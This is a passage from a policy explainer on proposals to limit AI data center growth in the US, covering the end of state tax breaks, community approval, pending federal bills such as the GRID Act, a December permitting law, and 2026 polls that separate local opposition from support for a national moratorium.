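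States could also stop subsidizing data centers. A 6 percent sales tax on the $5.6 billion of computing equipment in the 200 MW campus described earlier would be $336 million, about 4 percent of the project's total cost. A state that ended its sales tax exemption alone might lose projects to its neighbors, but developers would have less reason to move if every state did the same. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois proposed a two-year pause on incentives for new data centers, and a union of equipment operators, normally a Democratic ally, resisted it. Virginia's building trades council has also defended its state's tax breaks.

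Requiring community approval would let residents reject a project over noise, land use or water, or bargain for better terms. It would do less about electricity bills because a data center in one town can raise bills for everyone in the utility's service area, as the AI Now Institute points out.

| Measure | Main harm addressed | Who pays | Does building continue? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
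| Federal moratorium bill | AI risk, job losses, bills, pollution | Developers, builders and computing customers | No | In committee |
| GRID Act | Electricity bills | Data centers | Yes, off the grid | Introduced |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Electricity bills | Data centers, if states agree | Yes | Passed House, blocked in Senate |
| GRID Savings Act | Cost of transmission upgrades | Large data centers | Yes | Blocked in Senate |
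| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Electricity bills | Companies that signed | Yes | Voluntary |
| December permitting act | Slow permits, electricity bills | Large data centers | Yes, with faster permits | Law |
| End to tax breaks | Lost public revenue | Developers | Yes, at higher cost | Proposed in some states |
| Community approval | Local noise, land and water use | Developers, through concessions | Where residents agree | Required in some places |

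Like the moratorium bill, the other pending federal bills will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes them first.

### Whether weaker rules pass and bind

Supporters of a ban reply that companies can break voluntary promises and that legislators keep failing to pass binding rules. Food & Water Watch called the White House's actions in March "hollow platitudes." Noor reported that most Americans were skeptical of the companies' pledges and that critics consider them unenforceable.

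Some evidence for this view comes from state legislatures. Plautz found that union opposition helped defeat data center rules in Illinois and Pennsylvania in 2026. In Colorado, State Senator Cathy Kipp tried to win over labor groups by adding tax breaks to a bill on clean energy requirements, but they still opposed it and she withdrew it.

The congressional record is less clear. Democrats who wanted stricter rules stopped the House bill, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless." The permitting act signed in December then required federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their power and grid upgrades. This weakens ban supporters' argument about electricity bills, though regulators still have to carry out the requirement. The act does not address their argument about AI safety and jobs.

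A moratorium would also be harder to pass than the rules it is supposed to replace. The House bill on energy costs passed almost unanimously, while the moratorium bill has few cosponsors. Even if the new Congress passed a ban, Trump could veto it.

The threat of a moratorium may still help its supporters get stronger rules. Pallone said in July that data center construction should halt unless guardrails were put in place (Siegel 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Heinrich has said his bill would be a top priority if he became chair of the energy committee (E&E News, *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*).

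### What the polls asked

Most Americans oppose having an AI data center near them, but that does not mean most support a national ban. Someone who rejects a nearby site may accept one in another state.

| Poll in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, national, published in May | Construction of an AI data center in the respondent's local area | About 70% opposed, 48% strongly |
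| University of Massachusetts Amherst, national, August | An AI data center in the respondent's local community | 65% opposed |
| Quinnipiac, Pennsylvania voters, July | An AI data center in the respondent's community | 74% opposed |
| Bowling Green State University, Ohio residents, October | A temporary ban on new data center construction | 71% in favor |

The Gallup result is from *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). Roll Call reported that in the Massachusetts survey of 1,000 people, 76 percent of Democrats, 71 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed a local site. The Ohio question comes closest to the federal bill, but it concerned a temporary ban in a state where data centers were a major election issue.

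Sanders wrote after the midterms that a majority of Americans want a data center moratorium, Newsweek reported. He may be right, but polls about local sites cannot establish it. *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (Cawley, 2026) reports a poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed new facilities. That poll cannot establish it either, because people can oppose new data centers without wanting Congress to ban them.

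An October poll found that support for statewide moratoriums was weaker if AI companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental effects (Chalfant, 2026, *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*).

Many people have yet to form a firm opinion of data centers. The Pew Research Center found that views of data centers had become more negative since January, but that many Americans were unsure about or unfamiliar with them (Kennedy, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, 2026). In a June poll, few people said they knew a lot about data centers (CBS News, *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, 2026).
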